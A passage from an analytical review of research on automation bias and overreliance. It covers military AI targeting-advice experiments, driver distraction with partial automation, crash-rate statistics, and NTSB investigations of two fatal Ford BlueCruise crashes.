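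The count of people rejecting nine out of ten correct AI recommendations probably includes many who had already given the right answer and kept it when they saw that the AI agreed. They seem to have been counted as rejecting the advice because they did not switch. So high a rejection rate is otherwise hard to believe, since many of the participants said they thought AI was more accurate than humans.

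Kahn and colleagues appear to have kept all the rounds with AI advice, although they write that they kept only those in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each and got AI advice in about four-ninths of them, or about 1,560 rounds, which is close to the published 1,592. Keeping only the contradictions would have left about half as many. For the cadets, the same calculation of rounds with advice gives 524, compared with the published 516.

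The paper's supplement shows an example of a round in which the adviser, in that case a human analyst, agreed with the participant. It does not give a separate count of such rounds, so the explanation remains an inference from the published totals. A quick check of the original data would show whether it is correct.

If the inference is right, the two groups may differ much more than their similar figures suggest. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, they were already right in about 199 of their 258 correct-advice rounds. That leaves 59 disagreements, and they rejected the correct advice in about 30 of them, or roughly half. The public's first answers were right less often, so more of their refusals to switch must have been real rejections. If their first answers were right between 52% and 65% of the time, they rejected correct advice in roughly 70% to 80% of disagreements.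 These estimates are very rough, especially for the cadets, but they suggest that the cadets may have made better use of good advice as well as resisting bad advice. The correction could therefore strengthen the paper's main claim while removing its finding about aversion.

This problem does not affect the wrong-advice results in the same way. The researchers counted automation bias only when a person switched answers, so they did not count people who kept a wrong answer that matched the AI's advice. The 143 errors by the public and 20 by the cadets are errors however the results are interpreted, but the rates would be higher if the researchers divided them only by the rounds in which people could have made them.

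### When the soldier can see the target

An Australian experiment gave officer cadets a much clearer view and found no effect of AI. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 cadets twelve video clips of about 20 seconds each (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). The cadets played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. A stranger came into view holding, for example, a rifle or a camera, and the cadets could shoot by clicking the mouse.

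Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong ones, and some had none. The labels were like those from image-recognition software, with a box around each object and a word beside it. The researchers treated one decision in each clip as right under the laws of war and the orders they had given the cadets, which allowed firing only after "positive identification of hostile intent".

Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. The researchers think the cadets were confident enough in what they could see to ignore the software. A longer report on the project, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits this conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes.

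This limit is important because the labels gave the cadets little useful information. The order to fire depended on the stranger's intent, and the briefing said that civilians in the area carried weapons. A "rifle" label identifies something the cadet can already see, but does not show whether the man is about to use it. Ignoring such a label is good judgement if the picture is clear. An army would most want the software at night or when a figure is only a few pixels high, and the cadets might have paid more attention to the labels in those conditions.

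The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. Eighty-one people each watched twelve clips and made 972 decisions in total, or about 324 for each kind of label if the researchers divided them equally. An experiment of this size would more often than not miss a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8% caused by wrong labels, yet three extra mistakes in every hundred decisions to shoot would matter a great deal on a battlefield.

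### Approving a strike on a machine's word

The most direct evidence about serving soldiers comes from Israel. In *Black Box Warfare*, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026) built a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting. According to the abstract, reprinted in security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), they tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the study as an experimental survey.

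Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). The gap disappeared when participants got more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

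Shereshevsky disputes the common assumption among legal scholars that officers will approve whatever a machine recommends. He is right that they have often asserted this without evidence, and the study is a serious challenge to it. Soldiers approved fewer strikes when the recommendation came from AI, whereas soldiers who were overly deferential to AI would be expected to approve more.

But a lower approval rate for one source shows only that people prefer the other, not that the preference is justified. Suppose officers and software each recommend 100 strikes, and 90 of each 100 are right. A commander who cannot tell the good recommendations from the bad approves 80 of the officers' and 65 of the software's. On average, 8 of the officers' approved strikes and 6.5 of the software's will be wrong. The commander has been more cautious with the software but no better at finding its mistakes,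 since a tenth of the approved strikes are wrong either way.

If the software were right 97 times in 100, a commander with the same preference would be turning down the better source. If it were right 60 times in 100, the commander would still be approving far too many of its strikes. The approval rates would be the same in all three cases, so they can't show whether the commander's trust was well calibrated.

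Approval rates are also weak evidence about automation bias, because a commander can approve 65 of the 100 strikes the software recommends without opening any of the files. People may also rely too much on human analysts, so they could approve the software's recommendations less often than the analysts' and still rely on the software too much.

According to a reader's summary of the paper in a comment under Schneier's post, participants who were male, more conservative or more vengeful towards the adversary tended to approve more strikes. If the summary is right, approval depends partly on traits unrelated to the quality of the intelligence.

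The effect of added detail is ambiguous for the same reason. According to the abstract, the "explainable AI" features led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations. Detail can help an officer by showing, for example, that the newest picture is nine days old. It can also make a bad recommendation look better researched, much as Dzindolet's explanations made students rely on an aid even when they should not have. To separate these effects, an experimenter could attach strong evidence to some recommendations and weak evidence to others. Useful detail would raise approval of the well-supported recommendations and lower approval of the poorly supported ones.

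Some of the reluctance may be moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood right and wrong. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Someone who thinks this way could believe that the software identifies fighters accurately and still refuse to let it influence how many bystanders a strike may kill. This would explain why the gap in the Israeli study was widest when collateral damage was high. Calling this reluctance "algorithm aversion" is a little unfair, because the term implies that following the machine would have led to a better result, and people may disagree about which result is better.

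Paul Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) used a conjoint experiment to study attitudes in the US military. In such experiments, people compare or rate imaginary systems whose features vary at random, such as how closely a human supervises them, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects trust. Kahn and colleagues, summarising this paper and an earlier survey of cadets together, say that military respondents trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding" of how to use and oversee it. These findings can help people write rules for AI that officers will accept, but they concern what people say about systems they have only read about. An officer who insists on strict oversight in a survey may still check very little when many recommendations are waiting.

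### Why the findings differ

The experiments look less contradictory once one asks what people could check the advice against.

| Experiment | What people had besides the advice | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Memory of a picture shown for 0.65 seconds | Followed random advice in 58–67% of disagreements |
| Horowitz and Kahn | An aircraft with some features partly or completely hidden | Switched in 23% of rounds, probably nearly half of disagreements |
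| Kahn and colleagues, cadets only | An aircraft with enough visible features to identify it | Followed wrong AI advice in about 8% of wrong-advice rounds |
| Dobos and colleagues | Video of a person in view | Showed no detectable response to labels |

People deferred most when they had little other information, and least when they could see for themselves. The participants, tasks and advisers also differed between experiments, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself, but the same pattern appears within individual experiments. Holbrook's students who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence in it at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. In the nine-country survey, people who had done well during practice were less easily swayed.

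This pattern is partly reasonable, because it makes sense to rely on an adviser when one's own evidence is poor. It becomes dangerous when the adviser's evidence is poor too. A blurred picture or an old phone record can make both the officer's judgement and the software's output less reliable, and the officer is then most likely to defer when the software is most likely to be wrong.

The Israeli study does not fit into the table, because it measured approval and compared the AI with a human source. Its participants also faced a different choice, since approving a strike causes harm and refusing one usually feels like the cautious option. Holbrook's participants were reluctant to reclassify civilians as enemies, even though they deferred to the robot in most disagreements. The Israeli soldiers' caution about AI could be partly the same reluctance to kill on evidence they did not fully trust.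 An experiment in which the system sometimes advised against a strike that the soldier favoured would help separate reluctance to kill from distrust of machines. Soldiers who distrust machines should resist that advice too, while soldiers who are reluctant to kill should welcome it.

So far, there is little experimental evidence that officers will inevitably approve an AI's targets without scrutiny, and the Israeli results count against it, but there is even less evidence that officers can reliably catch the AI's mistakes. Only the West Point and Australian experiments gave future officers advice that the researchers knew was wrong, and in both, the screen showed the evidence needed to reject it. The officer in the first section has a well-formed recommendation but no confirmation of who is carrying the phone, a situation closer to that of Holbrook's participants. None of these studies observed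 people doing that officer's job, with real consequences, months of experience with one system and a queue of other targets.

The number of recommendations could affect the number of wrong strikes more than officers' willingness to approve each one. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. He worries that this speed would allow far more destruction even if every target were lawful. If instead a tenth of the recommendations from each source were wrong and officers could not spot the errors, approving 90% of the human recommendations would mean approving about 9 wrong strikes a year. Approving only 45% of the AI recommendations would mean approving about 820.

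## Drivers using automation on public roads

Millions of people drive with partial automation, so researchers can study the effects of weeks or months of use that short experiments miss. In naturalistic driving studies, researchers put cameras in cars and film volunteers on their ordinary trips. The footage shows what drivers do, but these studies cover few people and almost no crashes. Surveys and interviews reach more owners but depend on what owners notice and are willing to admit. Police, insurance and manufacturer records cover whole fleets but seldom show what the driver was doing, or even whether the system was on.

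### A month on film

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has filmed drivers in several studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 drivers from the Boston area who each borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance, and Pilot Assist, which also steers, though the driver is supposed to hold the wheel. After about 90 minutes of training, the drivers could use the car as they would their own.

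Analysts went through the video and noted when drivers did something that needed their eyes and a hand, such as eating, grooming or using a phone or the car's controls. They also noted when both hands were off the wheel. They counted only driving on motorway-type roads at more than 25 mph (40 km/h), about 139 hours in all.

Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The researchers had also recruited the third group under different rules, its training put more emphasis on the benefits of the automation, and its drivers spent more than twice as long on motorways as either of the other groups. The table shows the share of driving time each group spent on distracting tasks.

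| Group | Mode | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (10 drivers) | Manual | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| | Pilot Assist | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Second (10 drivers) | Manual | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| | Pilot Assist | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Third (9 drivers) | Manual | 15.2% | 18.7% |
| | Pilot Assist | 31.8% | 33.7% |

The first two groups began cautiously, but later did distracting things more than three times as much with Pilot Assist on as they had at the start. The third group was distracted for about a third of the time throughout. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) states that all three groups did distracting things more often with Pilot Assist than without it, but in the first two weeks two of them did so less often with it.

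The statistical evidence is also weaker than it appears in the table. Only two of the six comparisons between Pilot Assist and manual driving showed a significant increase in distraction: the second group in weeks 3–4 (odds ratio 3.32, 95% confidence interval 2.03–5.45) and the third group in weeks 1–2 (2.25, 1.10–4.58). The third group's ratio in weeks 3–4 was only 1.34, and not significant, once the model allowed for repeated observations of the same drivers, so a few heavy users may account for much of the gap in the table.

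Some of the most striking figures come from very little driving. The second group's odds of eating, grooming or doing similar tasks with Pilot Assist on were more than twenty times higher in the second half of the month than in the first. But the group's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a total of only 0.6 hours in the second half, so the increase is based on about nine minutes of such activity.

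Drivers rarely took both hands off the wheel. In the first group, hands-free driving rose from 0.5% to 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist on, compared with 0.6% in manual driving at the end of the month. The third group reached 2.0%, and the second hardly ever did it. Handling a phone to text or dial rose from 1.3% to 6.3% in the first group but stayed below 1% in the others. Reagan and colleagues note that Morando and colleagues (2021) saw far more hands-free driving in Teslas. They also cite that study and several others as finding that drivers with automation spend more time looking down or inside the car.

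### Did the automation cause the distraction?

The volunteers chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. If a driver turns it on and starts eating on an empty, straight road, this adds to the eating recorded with automation, although the easy road may have prompted both. Counting only motorway driving removes the biggest difference between roads, but not differences in traffic or weather.

Easy roads alone do not explain the pattern in the first two groups well. If these drivers had always saved Pilot Assist for easy stretches, they should have been more distracted with it from the first week. Another possible explanation is that the mix of users changed. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some drivers tried the system cautiously and then gave it up. If half the drivers were distracted 2% of the time with the system on and the other half 25%, and all used it equally, the average would be 13.5%.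 If the cautious half then stopped using it, the average would rise to 25%, even though nobody had become more complacent.

Researchers can reduce this problem by fixing the route. McDonnell, Simmons and colleagues (2023), whose work Reagan and colleagues discuss, tested the same people on the same interstates before and after six weeks with a partially automated car. After the six weeks, the drivers had a higher workload with the automation than without it. Their workload with automation had fallen since the first test, but only on the simpler interstate. This suggests that experience makes supervising the automation easier mainly on undemanding roads, though people may behave better on a test route than on their way to work.

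Adaptive cruise control alone seems to have a smaller effect. In an earlier IIHS and MIT study, drivers who often used it in a Range Rover Evoque were more likely to look at or pick up a phone with it on than when driving manually, and this tendency grew as they got used to it. But they were no more likely to take both hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. This makes sense because adaptive cruise control does not steer the car.

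A second IIHS and MIT study followed 14 people with no experience of partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, and set off 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. Autopilot measured attention only by the force on the steering wheel, and drivers had at least one hand on the wheel for about half of the warnings.

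Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage warnings rose by 26% per 1,000 miles, while the rate at which they escalated fell by 64%. In the seconds around each warning, drivers also looked away, did other things and let go of the wheel more often than before. They had apparently learned how long they could stay disengaged and what response the system required. This is good evidence that drivers adapt to a system's rules, but IIHS reports their behaviour only around warnings and does not compare it with manual driving. One person also accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car locked a driver out of Autopilot.

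More distraction does not necessarily mean more crashes, because the car may protect a distracted driver. Suppose that a distracted minute of manual driving is three times as risky as an attentive one. A driver who is distracted 15% of the time has an average risk of 1.30, where 1 is the risk of constant attention. If automation raises the distracted share to 32%, roughly as in the third Volvo group, the average rises to 1.64. The car would then have to prevent about a fifth of the crashes that would otherwise happen to bring the risk back to 1.30, and footage of 29 people is not enough to show whether it does.

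### What owners say

In 2022 IIHS published a survey of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan and Infiniti's ProPILOT Assist, and Tesla's Autopilot. CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving* reports that these users said they were more likely to eat, text or do other things unrelated to driving with the automation on.

IIHS partly blamed marketing, saying that advertisements for Super Cruise focused on hands-free driving and that the name Autopilot implied Tesla's system was more capable than it was. Tesla has said that Autopilot needs a fully attentive driver, and Nissan told CBT News that the name of its own system clearly describes an aid to the driver. A difference between brands would not prove that marketing is to blame, because people who already want a self-driving car may be more likely to buy a Tesla. Super Cruise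 also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, so its users may feel that the car is driving itself even if they know they have to watch the road.

Interviews give a better idea of how such habits form. *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) analysed hour-long telephone interviews with 60 drivers in Australia, aged 19 to 78. The paper, from Delft University of Technology, covers driver assistance in general, including parking cameras, warnings, cruise control and lane keeping.

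In the interviews, the clearest reports of lost skill were about parking. Several people found it hard to park a car without a camera or sensors, and one stopped just short of a pole in a car that had neither. There was much less evidence that people had become worse at steering or braking in traffic.

Some drivers also took more, or at least different, risks. One normally drove 10 km/h below the limit but set adaptive cruise control to the limit itself. Another switched it on when tired, expecting it to react faster, but admitted that they probably should not have been driving. This form of reliance is more worrying than eating at the wheel because the automation affects whether an unfit person drives.

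The same driver once found the car stopped at traffic lights, could not remember stopping, and realised that the cruise control had stopped it behind the car in front. The driver had come to expect the car to stop at lights, but it was only following other cars. On other occasions, with no car in front, the driver had to brake hard for a red light. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes a similar process in a study by Beggiato and colleagues. Fifteen people read the manual for adaptive cruise control and then drove with it ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, while they forgot limits they had read about but never encountered on the road.

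Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios conclude that over-reliance and complacency are common, but interviews like these can't show how common. They group quotations into themes and do not count how many people described each behaviour. Some of the quotations are about someone other than the speaker, usually a husband. The interviews are more useful for discovering behaviour that someone analysing film might not think to look for, such as using the car to cope with tiredness.

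Self-reports can understate or overstate how often drivers' attention lapses. A driver who does not notice a ten-second lapse cannot report it, and few people want to tell an interviewer that they text at the wheel. But a memorable near miss can make a rare lapse seem typical. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios add that many owners do not know which systems their cars have, so some may credit or blame the wrong one. Survey answers about "treating a car as self-driving" are also hard to compare, because the phrase may mean reading a book to one owner and resting a foot to another.

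### A crash rate that ignores the road

Carmakers often answer concerns about attention with crash statistics. They usually divide crashes with the system on by miles driven with it on, and compare the result with the rate for other driving. This comparison can be badly misleading because people use partial automation mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Statisticians call the amount and kind of driving a car does its exposure.

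Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, reports that interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the United States in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. Suppose that the average for all roads is 2 crashes per million miles. The rate is then about 0.77 on interstates and 2.43 elsewhere. Now suppose that a system has no effect on safety at all, and that drivers do 90% of their miles with it on interstates. Its crash rate is

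0.9 × 0.77 + 0.1 × 2.43 ≈ 0.94 per million miles.

| Driving | Share of miles on interstates | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All cars | 26% | 2.00 |
| System on, no effect on safety | 90% | 0.94 |
| System on, 50% more crashes on every road | 90% | 1.40 |

A system with no effect on safety would appear to cut crashes by 53% if its interstate miles were compared with average driving. Even a system that made every road 50% more dangerous would appear 30% safer than average. Comparing interstate miles with interstate miles removes this error, although the comparison could still be unfair if the automated cars were newer or their drivers older.

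Tesla's published crash rates do not account for the amount of motorway driving. Cicchino cites an analysis by Goodall (2024), who adjusted for this and found that the rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

Crash rates can also mislead when they count different kinds of crashes. Tesla typically counts crashes in which an airbag or similar explosive safety device went off, according to *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a report by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Airbags go off in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Comparing a rate based on airbags with a national rate based on police reports would therefore make an ordinary car look more than five times as safe as it is.

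### Insurance claims and police reports

Independent researchers have mostly compared cars of the same model with and without the equipment. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI, 2019), IIHS's sister organisation, reported early evidence that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes. HLDI was more doubtful by the following year. Insurance-Canada.ca (2020) reported that the Nissan sample covered just under 9,000 insured vehicle years and that the results were not statistically significant.

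In larger analyses that HLDI published in 2021, Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them, but partial automation brought no further reduction. BMWs with the same two features had 13% fewer of these claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding steering to create partial automation made no further difference.

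Cicchino found that the BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had a better emergency braking system, which used a camera as well as radar and on some models worked at higher speeds. Nobody could tell from the claims which of the two systems had prevented the crashes, so the 25% reduction is not clear evidence for adaptive cruise control.

Insurance claims also have the more basic limitation that they show neither the type of road nor whether the system was on (IIHS, 2024). Cicchino therefore used police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. She looked only at crashes on motorway-type roads that partial automation might prevent, namely those in which the car hit a vehicle in front or drifted out of its lane. She adjusted for factors including the drivers' age and sex.

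BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly fewer lane-departure crashes than those with lane departure prevention alone. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had lower crash rates on motorways, but also on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom have the system on. Something else about those cars or their owners therefore probably explains at least part of the difference. Better headlights are one possibility, but Cicchino had no record of which headlights each Rogue had.

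Cicchino concludes that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. IIHS's president, David Harkey, went further and called it "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats", which the data do not quite support. A modest benefit, or a modest increase in risk, would be very hard to detect in them. The Volvo drivers used Pilot Assist for only 23% of their motorway time. If BMW and Nissan owners used their systems for the same share of time, a system that prevented 20% of crashes while it was on would lower a car's total motorway crash rate by less than 5%.

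Results for General Motors are similar. Cicchino cites a comparison by Leslie and colleagues (2022) that found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between cars with and without Super Cruise. In a filmed study of Cadillac drivers, however, hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions. This may be because the system avoids trouble, or because drivers switch it off when they see trouble coming.

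The evidence for emergency braking is much stronger than the evidence for partial automation. Cicchino cites studies in which emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes by up to half, and Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) reports that crash-avoidance features on Mazdas from 2015 to 2023 reduced insurance claims. Carmakers sell these features in the same cars as partial automation, often in the same package, so a claim that "driver assistance" saves lives can be true of emergency braking without being proven for automated steering.

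At a March 2026 hearing on two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system, Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, criticised carmakers for marketing such systems as safety improvements. She showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat closes her eyes and pretends to conduct an orchestra. Ford says that BlueCruise is not fully autonomous and that it monitors drivers' attention, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO. Homendy also said that drivers are much more likely to focus on phones or screens when automation is on. The Volvo study only partly supports this. In the first group's last two weeks and the third group's first two, the odds of handling a phone to text or dial were significantly higher with Pilot Assist on than in manual driving. But combined use of phones and the car's controls did not rise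 significantly in any group.

### NHTSA's analysis of Autopilot crashes

NHTSA had access to something that insurers lack, the data logs and often the video from individual crashes. It reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been on. It set aside 489 of them, for example because the other vehicle was at fault, the data were insufficient or Autopilot had not been in use. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation that April, sorts the other 467 into three types:

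| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| Tesla left the road after losing grip, for example in the wet | 145 |
| Tesla left the road after the driver unintentionally switched off the steering | 111 |

The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these (54%), including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. In the 135 crashes where NHTSA could establish what the driver did, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

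NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged and that Autopilot's warnings did not keep them engaged, although they had met Tesla's own requirements for attention. The long sightlines are good evidence for this, because difficulty judging closing speed is a poor explanation for failing to avoid a hazard that was visible for five or ten seconds. It is a better explanation for the 42 crashes in which the hazard was visible for between two and five seconds.

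The figures for late braking do not show that Autopilot made it more common. Drivers who brake early mostly avoid the crash and so do not appear in the data, which means that late braking would be common among crashes in any car. NHTSA would have needed to compare these crashes with similar ones by people driving manually. The figures also do not show whether a driver who reacted late was looking at a phone or, like many of those on Volvo's test track, watching the hazard and waiting for the car to deal with it.

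The 111 unintentional switch-offs involved a different kind of error. A driver who turned the wheel hard enough cancelled the automatic steering, but the cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA analysed in most detail, the car crashed less than five seconds later. Like some of the drivers on the Gothenburg highway, these drivers were apparently wrong about which function was on. NHTSA found that other makers' systems paused when the driver steered and then resumed automatically. It called Tesla an outlier for combining a permissive system with weak checks on attention, and said that the name Autopilot might encourage overtrust.

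None of this gives a crash rate. Tesla receives data mainly from crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and only if the car's antenna survives and has a signal. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's data link had missed. Most other makers rely on customers to report crashes, so they probably miss more. These gaps affect the counts NHTSA has collected since 2021, when it ordered makers to report serious crashes in which partial automation was on within 30 seconds before the crash. Tesla accounted for nearly 70% of the first reports, but as Automotive Fleet noted, it also had about 830,000 cars with such systems on American roads.

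### After the recall

Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's warnings and reduce confusion about which functions were on. The following April, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, partly because of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Tesla Autopilot Probed by US After 20 Crashes in Four Months* (2024). Those crashes show that the update did not end the problem, but judging whether it reduced the problem would require knowing how many miles were driven before and after it.

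In August 2025 NHTSA began auditing crash reports that Tesla had submitted several months late or more, when the rules generally allowed one to five days (Money Talks News, *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices*, 2026). The delays matter because NHTSA learned of 510 of the 956 crashes in the Autopilot analysis through this reporting system.

Attention has since moved to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which drivers must still supervise. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an evaluation of manoeuvres in which the system broke traffic laws. In March 2026, it upgraded a Full Self-Driving investigation to an engineering analysis, a step that typically precedes a possible recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million cars, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. Because people also use Full Self-Driving on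 city streets, a fair assessment of its crash rate would have to compare city and motorway miles separately.

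## Transport accident investigations

Unlike fleet records, an accident investigation can often show what a driver was doing just before impact, because investigators may spend two years on a single crash and take apart the car's computers. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates road, sea and air accidents, and can recommend changes but not order them. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes in unusual detail two crashes in 2024 that killed three people. In both, the driver of a Ford was using BlueCruise, the company's hands-free partial automation.

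### How investigators infer overreliance

No instrument records overreliance, so investigators have to infer it. They start with the car's recorders, which may show whether the automation was on, how fast the car was going and whether anyone steered or braked. A driver-facing camera can also show where the driver was looking. Investigators then work out how long the hazard was visible and whether an attentive person could have responded in time. They also try to rule out other explanations, such as a mechanical fault, bad weather, alcohol or fatigue.

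The absence of braking is weak evidence of overtrust by itself. A driver who is asleep, drunk or reading a message leaves the same brake record as one who is waiting for the car to act. Gaze data can distinguish some of these cases. Interviews help less, because drivers forget and have legal reasons to be careful about what they say. The Ford driver in the first crash told police at the scene, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." About two weeks later, according to Ford's notes, he said he was "definitely paying attention to the road". The car's camera had recorded him looking away from the road for four of the last five seconds before the crash.

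The NTSB defines overreliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations it is not designed for. By that definition, any driver who stops watching the road with partial automation on is over-relying on it, whatever the reason. This works as a description, but the NTSB also uses the word to explain crashes, writing that a driver's distraction stemmed from overreliance. That explanation needs evidence that the driver looked away because he was depending on the car, beyond the fact that he looked away.

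A "probable cause" is the board's judgement of why one accident happened. It depends on what would have happened otherwise, for example that a driver watching the road would have steered around the obstacle. Researchers measure the size of automation's effect by comparing many drives with and without it. An investigator can be nearly certain that a driver crashed because he was looking at a screen, and still not know whether automation makes people look at screens more. The board also does not say how much alcohol, speed and overreliance each contributed to a crash.

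### San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E from San Antonio to Houston and following directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), about 5 mph over the limit, and the Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered to avoid the Honda.

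The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 1,300 feet (400 m), or 12 seconds. Police video and a laboratory examination of the bulbs indicate that at least some of its rear lights were on. The NTSB did not determine why the Honda had stopped. Its driver's blood alcohol was probably above 0.3 grams per decilitre, nearly four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver is impaired.

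BlueCruise uses a camera on the steering column to track the driver's eyes and gives an alert if the driver looks away from the road for five seconds straight. The driver in San Antonio got two alerts that combined a message with a chime, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The table shows where he looked in the last five seconds, calculated from the glance lengths that NTSB lists.

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked |
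|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen, which showed the navigation |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road |

He watched the road for one second in total, in three separate glances. (Another passage of the report gives 0.4 seconds, which does not match the list.) By the calculation given earlier, a driver at this speed can tell from its growing image alone that a car ahead has stopped only in about the last 4.3 seconds before reaching it. All three glances fell within that time.

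Each glance at the road restarted the five-second timer, because the system counted any forward look of at least 0.2 seconds, so it gave no further alert. It rated him attentive throughout the five seconds, with medium to high confidence. None of his looks at the screen exceeded the two seconds that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices allow, but they were dangerous because he barely looked at the road between them.

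The NTSB adds the glances that triggered the two alerts to the last five seconds and concludes that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The period should be a little longer, because the glance that triggered the alert 29 seconds before the end began at least five seconds before that alert. The total is a minimum, because it leaves out any shorter glances between the alerts.

This is fairly good evidence of overreliance. The driver kept looking back at the screen after two alerts, and his behaviour depended on the automation, because few people steering by hand could keep a car centred in its lane at 75 mph while looking elsewhere for four seconds out of five. People driving manually also look at navigation screens for too long, so the crash does not show that he would have been careful without BlueCruise.

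It is much less clear what he expected the car to do. NTSB concluded that he understood the system and its limits, because he had bought the car new, driven it nearly 12,000 miles and talked knowledgeably about the system to Ford. But above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way so that the car would not brake suddenly for signs and bridges. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but did not mention this limit, so an owner who had read the whole manual could still have expected the car to slow for the Honda. The driver's lawyer declined an interview, so only Ford and the police have been able to ask him what he expected.

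Two other uncertainties remain. The only image the camera saved, from two seconds before impact, shows the driver's left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open. According to the gaze data, he was looking at the centre screen at that moment, which could explain the lowered eyelids. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue, but the camera system could not detect drowsiness. The driver also had a second phone, and the company that provided its number never supplied the records.

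### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving another 2022 Mach-E through a work zone on Interstate 95. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph (117 km/h), where the limit was 45 mph (72 km/h), and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died. Again, neither the Ford nor its driver had braked or steered.

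This driver received one alert for looking away, 26 seconds before the crash. Throughout the last five seconds, the system classed her as looking through the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. The picture from two seconds before impact shows her sitting upright with both eyes open. Her left hand, at the edge of the picture, is wrapped around a dark, straight-edged object that is only partly in view.

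Investigators suspected that a phone had been resting on top of the steering wheel. They put another driver in the same model of car, matched his body and arm position to the picture, and asked him to look at a phone held there in two different orientations. Both times, the system classed his gaze as "Front Windshield". The camera faced the driver from the steering column and could not capture anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

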